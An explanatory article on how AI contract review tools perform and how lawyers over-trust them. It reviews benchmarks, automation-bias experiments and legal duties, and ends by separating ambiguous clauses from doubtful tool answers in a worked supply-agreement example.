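# How AI contract review tools should signal uncertainty to lawyers who may over-trust them

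## What contract review tools do and what the lawyer must still check

A contract review tool uses a language model to read a contract and report to a lawyer what the terms are, which ones are missing and which look risky. Law firms and in-house legal departments use these tools for work that once went to junior staff, such as reading a supplier's terms before signature or going through several hundred agreements when one company buys another. Each statement in the tool's report, such as "there is no assignment clause", is called a finding. The lawyer checks the findings as far as time allows, then advises the client.

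The lawyer's check is the weak point, because a lawyer who compares every finding with the contract saves little time. Most will check only some findings, and any errors in the rest will reach the client. How many errors they catch depends largely on whether the tool helps them choose which findings to check.

### The review tasks

The simplest job these tools do is extracting the parties, dates, renewal term and governing law. In the Law Society's *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review*, Iain Murdoch of the firm Mills & Reeve describes starting from a zip file of numbered scans and using software to find out what each document is. Murdoch adds that on a large transaction a firm might once have read only 10% of the leases or employment contracts, because the client would not pay for more. Now the firm can put all of them through a tool. Without the tool, then, many of these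 contracts would not have been read at all.

Tools also answer questions in ordinary language ("can the supplier assign this agreement without our consent?") and compare a contract with a playbook, a firm's or company's written list of the terms it prefers, tolerates and refuses. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of automated review at one company, reports that the company had 95 guidelines for non-disclosure agreements alone. For each guideline, the reviewer has to interpret the wording, work out which side of the deal the company is on, check whether the relevant safeguard is there, and decide whether the result breaks company policy. Mistaking the side can reverse the answer, because a broad duty of secrecy suits the party disclosing information and burdens the party receiving it.

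A report that a clause is missing is much harder to check than an extracted clause. The lawyer can check a quotation from clause 9 by looking at clause 9, but if the tool reports that no clause deals with assignment, the only full check is to read the whole contract.

Finally, tools propose edits. Microsoft's Copilot for Legal, which launched in October 2026, reviews agreements against playbooks and suggests edits as tracked changes in Word. It followed similar products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within five months, according to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026). Microsoft reported that more than 1,800 early users had generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten of the suggestions. This figure doesn't measure how many suggestions were right, because it would include any edits that a hurried lawyer accepted without checking.

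### An example agreement

Suppose a company is buying software, and its lawyer uploads the supply agreement to a review tool. Clause 12 caps the supplier's liability at "the fees paid in the preceding year". The agreement refers to a Schedule 3 for the data protection terms, and nobody uploaded Schedule 3. The lawyer asks what the supplier would owe after a data breach, and the tool returns this finding:

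> Clause 12 caps the supplier's liability at the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim. The cap applies to data breaches.

The tool's answer reads well, gives the right clause number and may be correct, but the words "12 months before the claim" are not in the contract. "The preceding year" could also mean the last calendar year or the last full year of the contract. Suppose the customer paid £100,000 on 1 July 2025, when the agreement began, and £300,000 on 1 July 2026, after adding users, and claims on 1 October 2026. The cap is £300,000 on the tool's reading and £100,000 on either of the other two.

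The second sentence has weaker support. Schedule 3 might set a separate cap for data breaches or remove the cap altogether, but the tool did not have that schedule to check. Nothing in the finding shows the lawyer that a document is missing.

Over-reliance means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, for example by copying an incorrect finding into the advice. By the 1990s, researchers on cockpit automation were distinguishing two forms of it. An error of commission means following wrong advice, as when the lawyer tells the client to count on £300,000. An error of omission means missing something because the tool did not flag it, as when the lawyer never asks for Schedule 3.

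Both often stem from automation complacency, which means checking less carefully because an automated aid is usually right. A lawyer who has checked fifty findings and found them all correct has a decent reason to skim the fifty-first, so complacency need not be laziness. Researchers have tested how often professionals in this position accept a mistake.

A better tool could have flagged clause 12, telling the lawyer what to check and why. On data breaches, it could have abstained, which means declining to answer and saying so. Or it could have escalated the question, passing it to a named person able to settle it, perhaps whoever negotiated the deal. All of these depend on the tool having a usable measure of its uncertainty. The usual standard for that measure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90% of the findings it gives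 90% confidence are right.

### Two public datasets

Much of the research on these questions rests on two collections of contracts, so it helps to know what is in them.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, described in *CUAD* (2021). It holds 510 commercial contracts of 25 types, ranging from a few pages to more than a hundred. In them, 13,101 clauses are marked, covering 41 kinds that a lawyer would want to see, such as renewal terms and licence grants. According to *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the contracts come from filings with the US securities regulator, and law students supervised by experienced lawyers marked the clauses after 70 to 100 hours of training. About 70% of the questions in the test set have no matching clause, so a model has to recognise that a clause is missing more than twice as often as it has to find one.

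CUAD is useful for finding a tool's errors because the contract text alone settles whether an answer is right. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), an audit of invented content in legal AI, uses the dataset for that reason and sorts CUAD's 41 clause types by what is hardest to verify in each. In the largest group, 27 types mostly about obligations, the typical dangers are a change in a verb's force, such as "may" becoming "shall", and a dropped condition. Both are hard to spot in a fluent summary.

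Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning published the second dataset, ContractNLI, also in 2021. It contains 607 non-disclosure agreements, each paired with the same 17 statements. One statement, which *CEBench* (2024) reproduces, is "Receiving Party may independently develop information similar to Confidential Information". For each statement, the model must decide whether the agreement supports it, contradicts it or does not mention it, and point to the passages that prove the answer. The "not mentioned" label makes the dataset valuable here because it tests whether a model can recognize when a contract does not address a point.

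Both datasets have limits, so high scores on either deserve some suspicion. Liu and colleagues think ContractNLI differs significantly from real contract review, and its non-disclosure agreements are among the shorter and more standard contracts a lawyer sees. The datasets' age also matters, because once the questions and answers of a public test are online, any later model may have trained on them. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Thomson*, a report on a model that Thomson Reuters trained for legal and other professional work.

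### How accurate the tools are in 2026

Performance varies widely by task. Most of the figures below are for models alone, rather than the products that firms buy, which add playbooks, search and their own checks.

Models are fairly good at answering questions about text they are given. On *CorpFin*, a test about long credit agreements run by the benchmarking company Vals AI, the best model, Claude Opus 5, answered 73.19% of questions correctly in August 2026. Vals AI then retired the test as saturated. It is odd for a test to saturate at 73%, and it is unclear how much of the remaining quarter is due to model error and how much to a flawed answer key. On a broad set of open-source legal reasoning tasks, the best score in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* was 88.56% in October.

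Models have more trouble recognizing when a contract doesn't mention something. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested open models, which a firm can run on its own machines, on ContractNLI. Google's Gemma-4 26B classified 81% of the statements correctly, and the smaller Gemma-4 E4B about 75%. Of roughly 903 statements that the agreements did not mention, E4B labeled 289 as supported and 101 as contradicted, so it reported a term in 43% of the cases where the contract was silent. It seldom made the opposite mistake, marking only 32 of 968 supported statements as not mentioned. The 26B model reported a term in about 26% of the silent cases. Commercial models probably do better, but there is no reason to think the problem is confined to small models.

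Models can also err in the other direction. Liu and colleagues tested mid-2025 models on CUAD and noticed that some open models answered "no related clause" when there was one. The rate ranged from zero to 31% across the open models and was 7% for GPT-4.1. The best overall F1 score in the study was 0.644, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many of the right clauses a model finds with how many of its answers are right. A buyer therefore can't assume which way a tool errs without testing it both on questions where the contract has the relevant clause and on questions where it doesn't.

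One plausible reason models report terms that aren't there is that they have learned what contracts usually contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a clause in each of 119 recent contracts and asked six models to infer what it provided. They were right 87% of the time. Accuracy rose to 93.6% when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, and fell to about 60% when the researchers flipped contracts to point the other way. This ability is a hazard in contract review because a model that guesses the contents of a missing schedule this well will be right often enough that lawyers stop looking for the schedule, but will fail on the unusual deals where it matters most.

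AI models miss many errors when they proofread contracts. *ContractScrub* tests them on contracts that experienced lawyers wrote to include misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent language. Only one frontier model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across error categories. Chen and colleagues later ran the same benchmark and reported scores of 65.4 for GPT-5.4 and 61.7 for Claude Opus 4.8.

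Results get worse again when the model must decide what matters. Crosby, a law firm built around AI, and the data company micro1 launched a negotiation benchmark in June 2026, as Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reported. Each model receives a software services agreement in Word, a playbook for its side and a description of the deal, and returns a marked-up contract. Three language models then grade the edits against criteria written by practising attorneys. micro1 reports a top score of 50.5%, for GPT-5.5. Scores ranged from 18% to 30% on the opening turn, before the other side has marked up the contract, although the attorneys agreed most about what needed changing at that stage.

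In the same benchmark, the models met 80% to 99% of the criteria where the attorneys would have accepted the other side's edit, but only 6% to 50% where the attorneys would have pushed back. Someone relying on such a tool would see few bad suggestions but could easily make errors of omission, missing problems because the tool did not flag them. A model can lose points for a sensible edit that no attorney made, so the 50.5% score does not mean that half the model's work was wrong. The gap between accepting and rejecting edits is harder to explain this way. In a much smaller test from *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a project on Japanese law, Claude Opus also missed many points, raising a little under half of those expected when it reviewed clauses from government model contracts.

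The Schedule 3 problem is whether the model detects that it lacks something it needs. Chen and colleagues included a test of this, using legal questions that omit a necessary fact such as the jurisdiction. The twelve models they compared scored between 47 and 59, which is not encouraging. The test covers missing facts in a question rather than missing pages in a contract, but it is the closer of the two measures to the Schedule 3 problem.

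The newest models look much stronger on some measures. The legal AI company Harvey maintains a benchmark of 120 private tasks across 24 practice areas, and contract work is only part of it. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, released in November 2026, met 94.4% of the individual criteria but earned full marks on only 20.8% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led a separate run, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, with 96.30% of criteria met and full marks on 27.08% of tasks. The two runs use different scoring, so their results are not comparable, but in both the model met most criteria and earned full marks on fewer than a third of tasks. If a tool's findings were wrong as often as Astra missed criteria, a report with 50 findings would contain about three errors, and nothing would show the lawyer which findings were wrong.

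Some of these models now rarely make things up. Artificial Analysis counted 0.03 serious hallucinations per task for Astra for Law, so most of its errors must have been points it missed or handled badly. Others still do, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which met 96.0% of the criteria, more than Astra, but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task. A buyer who compared only the share of criteria met would choose Muse Spark despite its much higher hallucination rate.

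Varun Magesh and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), found that legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That figure still circulates, but the study tested 2024 versions of the products on questions about the law, which they answered with cases and statutes. It did not test contract review, so the figure should not be used as an estimate of how often contract review tools are wrong now.

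### Who answers for a mistake

The main US guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer may not hand professional judgement over to a generative AI tool, and how much the lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer tests a contract review tool by reading a smaller set of contracts and comparing them with the tool's summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read every contract in the full set.

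This is sensible but a little generous. A tool that makes no mistakes on twenty contracts could still have a true error rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing it on ordinary contracts also gives little evidence of how it will handle one with a missing schedule.

English law takes a similar position. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), a case about fictitious citations, the Divisional Court said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. In contract review, the authoritative source would be the contract itself, though the court did not discuss that use. Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths says more broadly in LexisNexis' *Scaling up* that the firm remains accountable for the final work product, and that a mistake could lead to negligence claims or a regulatory breach.

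The European Union's AI Act goes further than either, because it addresses the tool's design as well as the user's conduct. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and ordinary contract review is almost certainly not one of them. The nearest entry in the Act's annex of high-risk uses concerns AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or that does a similar job in alternative dispute resolution. That entry might well cover an arbitrator who used a tool to interpret clause 12 in a dispute, but it would not cover a company's lawyer who used the same tool before signing. The Act as passed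 in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses in the annex. Anyone whose tool is covered should check which date is in force. Article 14 does not bind anyone else, though it is still a useful guide for designing these tools.

*Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports on a mid-2026 LexisNexis survey of 543 UK legal professionals. It found that 94% used AI, up from 61% a year earlier, and 53% used it for document review. The share worried about inaccurate or fabricated output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83%. Another concern was becoming too reliant on AI, which worried 52%, while only 9% were concerned that it would give them more work to review. One in ten said they depended on AI to do their jobs, and 15% did in large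 law firms. LexisNexis sells legal AI, so it has an interest in the finding that lawyers prefer tools grounded in legal sources, but it has less to gain from the figures on worry. The survey does not show whether the worried lawyers catch more of the errors.

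## How often professionals accept a tool's mistakes

The catch rate is the share of a tool's errors that the reviewing lawyer notices and corrects. In experiments, it has ranged from about one in seven to about four in five. Most participants were law students, legal staff or paid online workers, so neither figure should be used unadjusted in a business case for a contract review tool. The reasons the rate varies are more useful, because the people who build or buy a tool control some of them.

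### Legal staff checking non-disclosure agreements

The experiment closest to contract review used the agreements and statements in ContractNLI. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, recruited people online who had a degree in administration and law and worked in legal functions. For each of six agreements, participants answered a simple question to prove they had looked at it, then had seven minutes to decide how a statement related to the text. In the basic version, they could click a button to see a model's answer and its confidence. The researchers wanted people to think before they looked, so the button appeared only after half a minute or more, and nobody could move on in under 90 seconds.

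Across five versions of the experiment, reviewers using the model scored between 9.6 and 18.5 F1 points below the model alone. In the basic version, they were right on 76% of the statements the model got right and 28% of those it got wrong. Their accuracy on the statements the model got wrong ranged from 14% to 28% across the five versions.

The model got about 90% of statements right on the full test set, so 100 statements would include about 10 wrong answers. At the basic version's rates, the reviewers would correct about 3 of those 10 but get about 22 of the other 90 wrong, finishing with about 71 correct. Accepting every answer unread would give 90. Most of the reviewers' errors would therefore come from going against correct answers. On average, they opened the model's answer for fewer than four of their six statements, so part of the time they weren't relying on the tool at all.

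They also had little sense of when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged between moderate and high even on wrong decisions, and people given an "I don't know" option chose it at most 3% of the time.

The 28% may not carry over to a current tool. The model was Flan-T5-3B, a small model trained for this one task, and it gave a label where a modern tool would write a persuasive paragraph. It still did better on this dataset than the much newer Gemma-4 26B. The sample was also small. The five versions produced 1,108 answers in total, which at the model's error rate means roughly 25 wrong model answers per version, so the difference between a 14% and a 28% catch rate could be three or four statements.

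A bigger worry is that the answer key may contain mistakes. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 43 people only statements that the model had got wrong and told them so, yet they scored an F1 of 34.2%. Five participants objected to the official answers. One of the researchers reread 29 of the disputed or difficult examples and changed the official answer in 11 of them, which raised the participants' score on those 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. This recheck favored the participants, because the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning. Even so, some of the supposed errors that reviewers missed in the main experiment were probably not errors.

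Agreeing with a wrong answer also doesn't prove that a reviewer relied on it. When the reviewers and the model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time. Two people guessing independently between the two wrong labels would match about half the time, so the higher rate suggests reliance. But a carve-out buried in a long sentence can mislead a person and a model in the same way. To distinguish reliance from shared misreading, researchers would have to collect each reviewer's unaided answer first, then count how often reviewers abandon a right answer after seeing the tool's answer.

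The researchers had adjusted the model's confidence scores to calibrate them, but later found no correlation between the scores shown to reviewers and whether the model's answers were right. The reviewers' poor catch rate is therefore weak evidence about how they would respond to a useful score.

### Sending people only the doubtful answers

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also tested deferral, in which a second model flags the answers likely to be wrong and people review only those. They gave three language models the agreement, the statement and the first model's answer, and had each decide whether a person should review that answer. Llama-2-13B flagged at most 10% of the errors, GPT-4o flagged 17.5% after seeing 30 examples, and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained for the task flagged 30%.

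Deferral is attractive because it could save time. The first model was wrong on 237 of 2,091 test statements, and reviewers took an average of 212 seconds per statement. At that rate, checking every statement would take 123 hours, while checking only the 237 errors would take 14. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate that if people checked only the errors, the combined F1 score would reach 92.6%, nearly 14 points above their best result with people reviewing everything.

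That estimate assumes a perfect deferral model, and the best real one fell far short. If the model caught 30% of the errors, about 166 of the 237 would go through unreviewed, and any correct answers sent to the lawyer by mistake would add to the 14 hours. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably catch more. How many more they would catch is very important, because under this arrangement the lawyer doesn't review the errors the model misses.

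### Law students reviewing default judgments

A much more encouraging result comes from the Los Angeles courts. When a defendant never responds to a claim, the court can give the claimant a default judgment, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the law. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on each debt collection case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 approved cases and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment.

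They then built a review tool on GPT-4.1. It extracts quotations from the filings, confirms that each one appears there, and marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with a link to the page. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. About half of the students, chosen at random, used the tool, and the rest worked without it.

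The students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Their accuracy improved most on tasks that required finding a fact in the exhibits. It rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment, and from 86% to 95% on the balance when the lender wrote off the debt. Accuracy in checking that the claimant had not asked for more money than in the original complaint rose only from 90% to 91%.

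These students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but Worledge and colleagues still saw a little over-reliance. On the cases where the tool was wrong, students using it tended to do slightly worse than students who had never seen its advice. Their gains on the other cases were larger than this loss. On six of the seven requirements, the students with the tool also scored one to three points higher than the tool alone. This difference was too small to be statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the non-disclosure experiment.

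Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Students without the tool rejected too much. On the payment date, only 41% of their rejections were justified, compared with 57% with the tool. Detection of real defects improved less evenly. With the tool, students caught 94% of the 18 excessive claims, up from 61% without it, but they still missed about a third of the 19 address defects and half of the six gaps in the chain of ownership. For a contract lawyer, missing a problem usually does more harm than raising a spurious one, so the gain might be less useful in contract review than the overall accuracy figure suggests.

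The tool gave yes-or-no advice with citations and never indicated uncertainty. The trial is therefore good evidence for quotations that a reviewer can check quickly, but it did not test flags or abstention. The participants were also new to the task and worked for only one session, using a tool that the researchers had built. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

Worledge and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that had a similar result for quotations. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students either AI highlights or AI summaries of legal complaints. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

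### Law students accepting edits to their own memos

Review tools also propose edits, and a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota is relevant to how people handle them. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz ran the trial with about 100 upper-level law students, mainly to test whether early use of AI weakens a student's later reasoning. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo summarising the law from five sources, and the other wrote theirs unaided. Both groups then worked without AI to take a closed-book test and apply the law to a client's problem.

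The professors had predicted that the AI group would do worse after losing the tool, but it did better. Replying to a critic on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), Schwarcz attributed this to the AI helping students understand the sources, and conceded that breaking the work into fixed steps was artificial. The result is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that reading a tool's summary first doesn't necessarily stop a lawyer from thinking.

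In the last stage, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that weak memos improved, while strong ones often got slightly worse. The people who wrote the strong memos had already read the material and worked out a good answer, so this looks like over-reliance by the people best placed to resist it.

Some of the decline could be due to chance in grading. Any set of top-graded memos includes a few that scored higher than they deserved, and those tend to score lower the second time regardless of the edits. No group revised without AI, so the trial cannot show how much of the decline came from the edits. Schwarcz told Law360 (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*) that fatigue and time pressure may have contributed, and he advises lawyers to limit their use of AI when they are tired or rushed.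 The advice is sensible, but the trial did not test it because the professors did not vary the time limit.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested how often people accept an AI tool's mistakes in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), though with puzzles rather than legal work. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and an optional ChatGPT window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always confidently and with a short explanation.

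In the first experiment, people opened the chat on about half the problems. When they opened it and the assistant was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without an assistant solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with a correct assistant available solved 71.0% and those with a faulty one solved 31.5%. Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence by almost 12 points, even though half of its answers were wrong.

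The 79.8% figure overstates how much the assistant misled people. More than half of unaided answers were wrong, and the assistant gave the wrong answer that the puzzles tempt people to give, so many of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the whole drop came from the half of problems where people opened the chat, a wrong answer from the assistant lowered accuracy on those problems by about 27 percentage points. This is still a large effect for a tool that people were free to ignore.

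In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Time pressure barely changed how often they followed wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% with no limit), but it lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. A hurried lawyer may trust the tool no more than an unhurried one, but will have less independent work to check its answer against. A lawyer with an hour left and eighty findings to review will also leave most of them unchecked, an effect of deadlines that these puzzles could not measure.

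The third experiment offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told people immediately whether they were right. Among those who consulted the assistant, this raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of everything. But even with the money and the feedback, people solved only 45.5% of problems when the assistant was faulty, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant.

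Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. In the non-disclosure experiment, feedback without extra pay raised reviewers' accuracy from 77% to 84% when the model was right. It also raised the share of the model's errors they caught from 14% to 27%, though there were very few errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a large experiment, pay without feedback had no effect, but the bonus was only 75 pence for the top tenth of participants. Feedback therefore looks more promising than pay, though the evidence is far from conclusive. Lawyers seldom get feedback, since a mistake such as a misread liability cap may come to light years after signature, or never.

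The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates automation bias with an experiment by Beck and colleagues on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the workers also had to supply the right figure when they marked one as wrong.

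Having to supply the right figure made people challenge fewer statements, so more errors got through. It also made them less likely to reject correct figures, so overall accuracy was about the same (68% with the extra step and 66% without). In contract review, missing an error usually does more harm than querying something that turns out to be fine, so the similar accuracy understates the harm of the extra step. A tool that lets lawyers mark a finding as doubtful without writing the correction on the spot avoids that deterrent.

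The type of error mattered much more than the extra step. The workers caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The same difference applies to the supply agreement's liability cap. Most lawyers would notice if the tool cited clause 21 instead of clause 12, but noticing that "the 12 months before the claim" is one reading of "the preceding year" requires interpreting the clause as well as comparing the wording.

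People who viewed AI favourably also accepted more of its errors, both in this experiment and in Shaw and Nave's. A firm that pilots a review tool with its most enthusiastic volunteers may therefore be choosing the reviewers least likely to notice the tool's mistakes.

### Why people stop checking

In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed automation complacency to how people divide their attention. People doing several things at once shift their attention away from the task that an automated aid usually gets right, and complacency appears mainly under that kind of load. Each skipped check that causes no trouble makes the next one easier to skip. They concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not stop it.

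On this account, lawyers have more incentive to stop checking as the tool improves. If each check takes two minutes and one finding in 20 is wrong, the lawyer spends 40 minutes for each error found. If one in 100 is wrong, that rises to 200 minutes, and a client paying by the hour may reasonably ask why. If lawyers then check less, a more accurate tool can leave as many mistakes in the advice as a worse one. For example, four errors get through whether the tool makes 10 errors per 100 findings and the lawyer catches 60% of them, or it makes 5 and the lawyer catches 20%.

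Reading long documents adds to the problem. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, note that searching text or images is tiring, and that tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Lawyers who review contracts this way miss problems that the tool did not highlight.

Short experiments are badly suited to measuring complacency. The non-disclosure reviewers each saw six statements and, on average, fewer than one model error. The default judgment students made 84 decisions and saw about six wrong recommendations. Beck and colleagues tried to create an early impression by making the first three AI answers either all right or all wrong, but this had no effect on how people handled the next seven. However, three correct answers are far fewer than a user would see over months with an accurate tool.

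Over months, reviewers may also lose the skill that checking requires. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which regular reliance on AI during endoscopy, the examination of the body's interior with a camera, appeared to weaken doctors' ability to diagnose without it. In contract review, a similar loss of skill could lead lawyers to accept wrong answers. A junior lawyer who has read few contracts from beginning to end will be slower to notice that something is missing from one.

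### Does expertise protect?

Ziadeh and Knoche are more hopeful about experts than Parasuraman and Manzey were. Among the studies they reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three tested experts on work resembling their own and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

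The experts in these studies tended to do better than the online workers, but the studies don't show how much of the difference came from expertise, because the experts were also doing something they cared about. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the difference to motivation. If they are right, an experienced lawyer who is bored and behind schedule may do little better than an online worker.

The experiment on non-disclosure agreements doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its participants had legal training and a realistic task, and their catch rate was still poor, but they were working through an online platform for a fictional client. In a small trial beforehand, all five participants correctly judged a statement about a short agreement, and four of five did so for a longer one. The participants seem to have been able to do the work, but to have lost accuracy because of the time limit,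 the number of agreements, or both.

Seeing a tool make mistakes might also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. The survey cannot show which came first, since students who check more will also find more fabrications.

Knowledge ought to help most with errors that depend on meaning, the kind that only 31% of Beck and colleagues' untrained workers caught. An experienced lawyer has seen enough liability caps to know that "the preceding year" causes arguments. But experience could also make some errors harder to catch. A cap based on the 12 months before the claim is common, so a finding that wrongly reports one will look right to a lawyer who has read hundreds of them. None of these experiments tested that possibility, which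 would be worth testing because models also tend to fill gaps with the usual term.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in so many respects that their catch rates aren't measurements of the same thing.

| Experiment | Reviewers and task | Share of AI answers that were wrong | What happened on the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | Legal staff, non-disclosure agreements | About 11% | Reviewers were right 14% to 28% of the time |
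| Worledge and colleagues | Law students, default judgments | 2% to 13%, depending on the requirement | Reviewers caught most |
| Shaw and Nave | Laboratory and online participants, puzzles | About half | Those who consulted the AI rejected 20% to 42% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers, emissions tables | Four of the seven that counted | Reviewers caught 31% to 82%, depending on the error |

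Ease of checking probably explains most of the difference between the two legal experiments. A student could check the date of a last payment by reading the quoted sentence and clicking through to the page. A reviewer deciding whether a non-disclosure agreement allowed something had to read much of the agreement regardless of the model's answer, so the answer saved little work. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues similarly conclude that reviewers who put in enough effort to judge the model's answer no longer need it.

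*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review of computer advice to clinicians, which found that clinicians made errors by following wrong advice and that the effort they put into verifying it was one of the factors involved. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise.

Highlighting did not protect the non-disclosure reviewers from the tool's mistakes, but this result may not apply to quotations. The highlights marked the words that had most influenced the model's calculation, up to a fifth of the important words in the agreement, whereas the default judgment tool chose whole passages as evidence for a stated conclusion. Some non-disclosure reviewers did say that the highlights helped them find the right part of the agreement, even when the model had drawn the wrong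 conclusion from it. This is a reason for contract tools to quote the relevant text, but also a reason for caution, since a correct quotation can make a bad interpretation look well supported.

How often a tool errs should also affect the share of its mistakes that people catch. Half of the answers in the puzzle experiments were wrong, as were more than half in the part of the emissions experiment that counted. Errors that frequent gave people good reason to stay alert, but many still didn't. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, people would catch an even smaller share of mistakes from a tool that is wrong once in fifty findings.

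Practicing lawyers, though, may well check harder than the participants did, because they risk a negligence claim or an angry client and the participants did not. The International AI Safety Report lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to change the size of automation bias. How much professional liability would raise the catch rate is unknown, and the worst conditions for checking, such as a late night before a morning signing, tend to occur when the stakes are highest.

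A single contract report can contain findings from both ends of this range. A renewal date with its clause quoted beside it is close to the default judgment task, and a lawyer can confirm it in seconds. "There is no assignment clause" and "the cap applies to data breaches" take far longer to confirm. If a tool words all three with equal confidence, it gives the lawyer no reason to spend longer on the last two, where the lawyer is most likely to miss a mistake.

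## Telling an ambiguous clause from a doubtful answer

If the tool marks its finding on clause 12 as "uncertain", the lawyer knows that something needs checking, but not what. The supply agreement raises at least five different problems that a tool could report as uncertainty, and solving one does little to solve the others. For example, rereading the clause won't supply the missing Schedule 3, and finding the schedule probably won't show which year "the preceding year" means.

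### Five problems in one agreement

"The preceding year" is ambiguous because competent lawyers could reasonably read it in more than one way, and more careful reading won't settle it. Before the parties sign, the lawyer can redraft the clause to refer to "the 12 months ending on the day the customer notifies the claim". After they sign, the lawyer can usually only predict how a court would read the words and tell the client what is at stake if the prediction is wrong.

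A finding can also be doubtful when the contract is clear. Suppose clause 23, under the heading "General", forbids either party to transfer its rights without the other's consent. The tool reports that there is no assignment clause, perhaps because clause 23 never uses the word "assign". Lawyers would not disagree about this clause, and anyone who reads it can correct the tool's mistake.

Schedule 3 is missing, so somebody has to ask for it. Even a correct answer about data breaches would be poor evidence that the tool had what it needed. *Generative Gap Filling* reports a check in which models saw descriptions of contract disputes but not the contracts, and still picked the winner in many of them. A test that only counts right answers would reward this kind of guessing.

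The law may be unsettled or vary from place to place. Suppose the supplier's draft chooses California law, the customer wants English law, and the two sides discussed the cap by email. The choice of law affects whether a court would consider those emails, so a tool could read every word of clause 12 correctly and still be wrong about its effect. Wang (2024), in *Prompts and Large Language Models*, cites a test by the law firm Allens in which models' answers about Australian law showed "infection" from the law of larger jurisdictions. The test dates from May 2024 and newer models probably do better, but a tool should still state which law its answer assumes.

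Finally, some questions are commercial choices that only the client can make, such as whether to accept a £300,000 liability cap when a data breach could cost it £2 million. The client might demand a higher cap, buy insurance or take the risk because the software is cheap. Labelling the cap "high risk" assumes an answer, unless the client's playbook supplies one.

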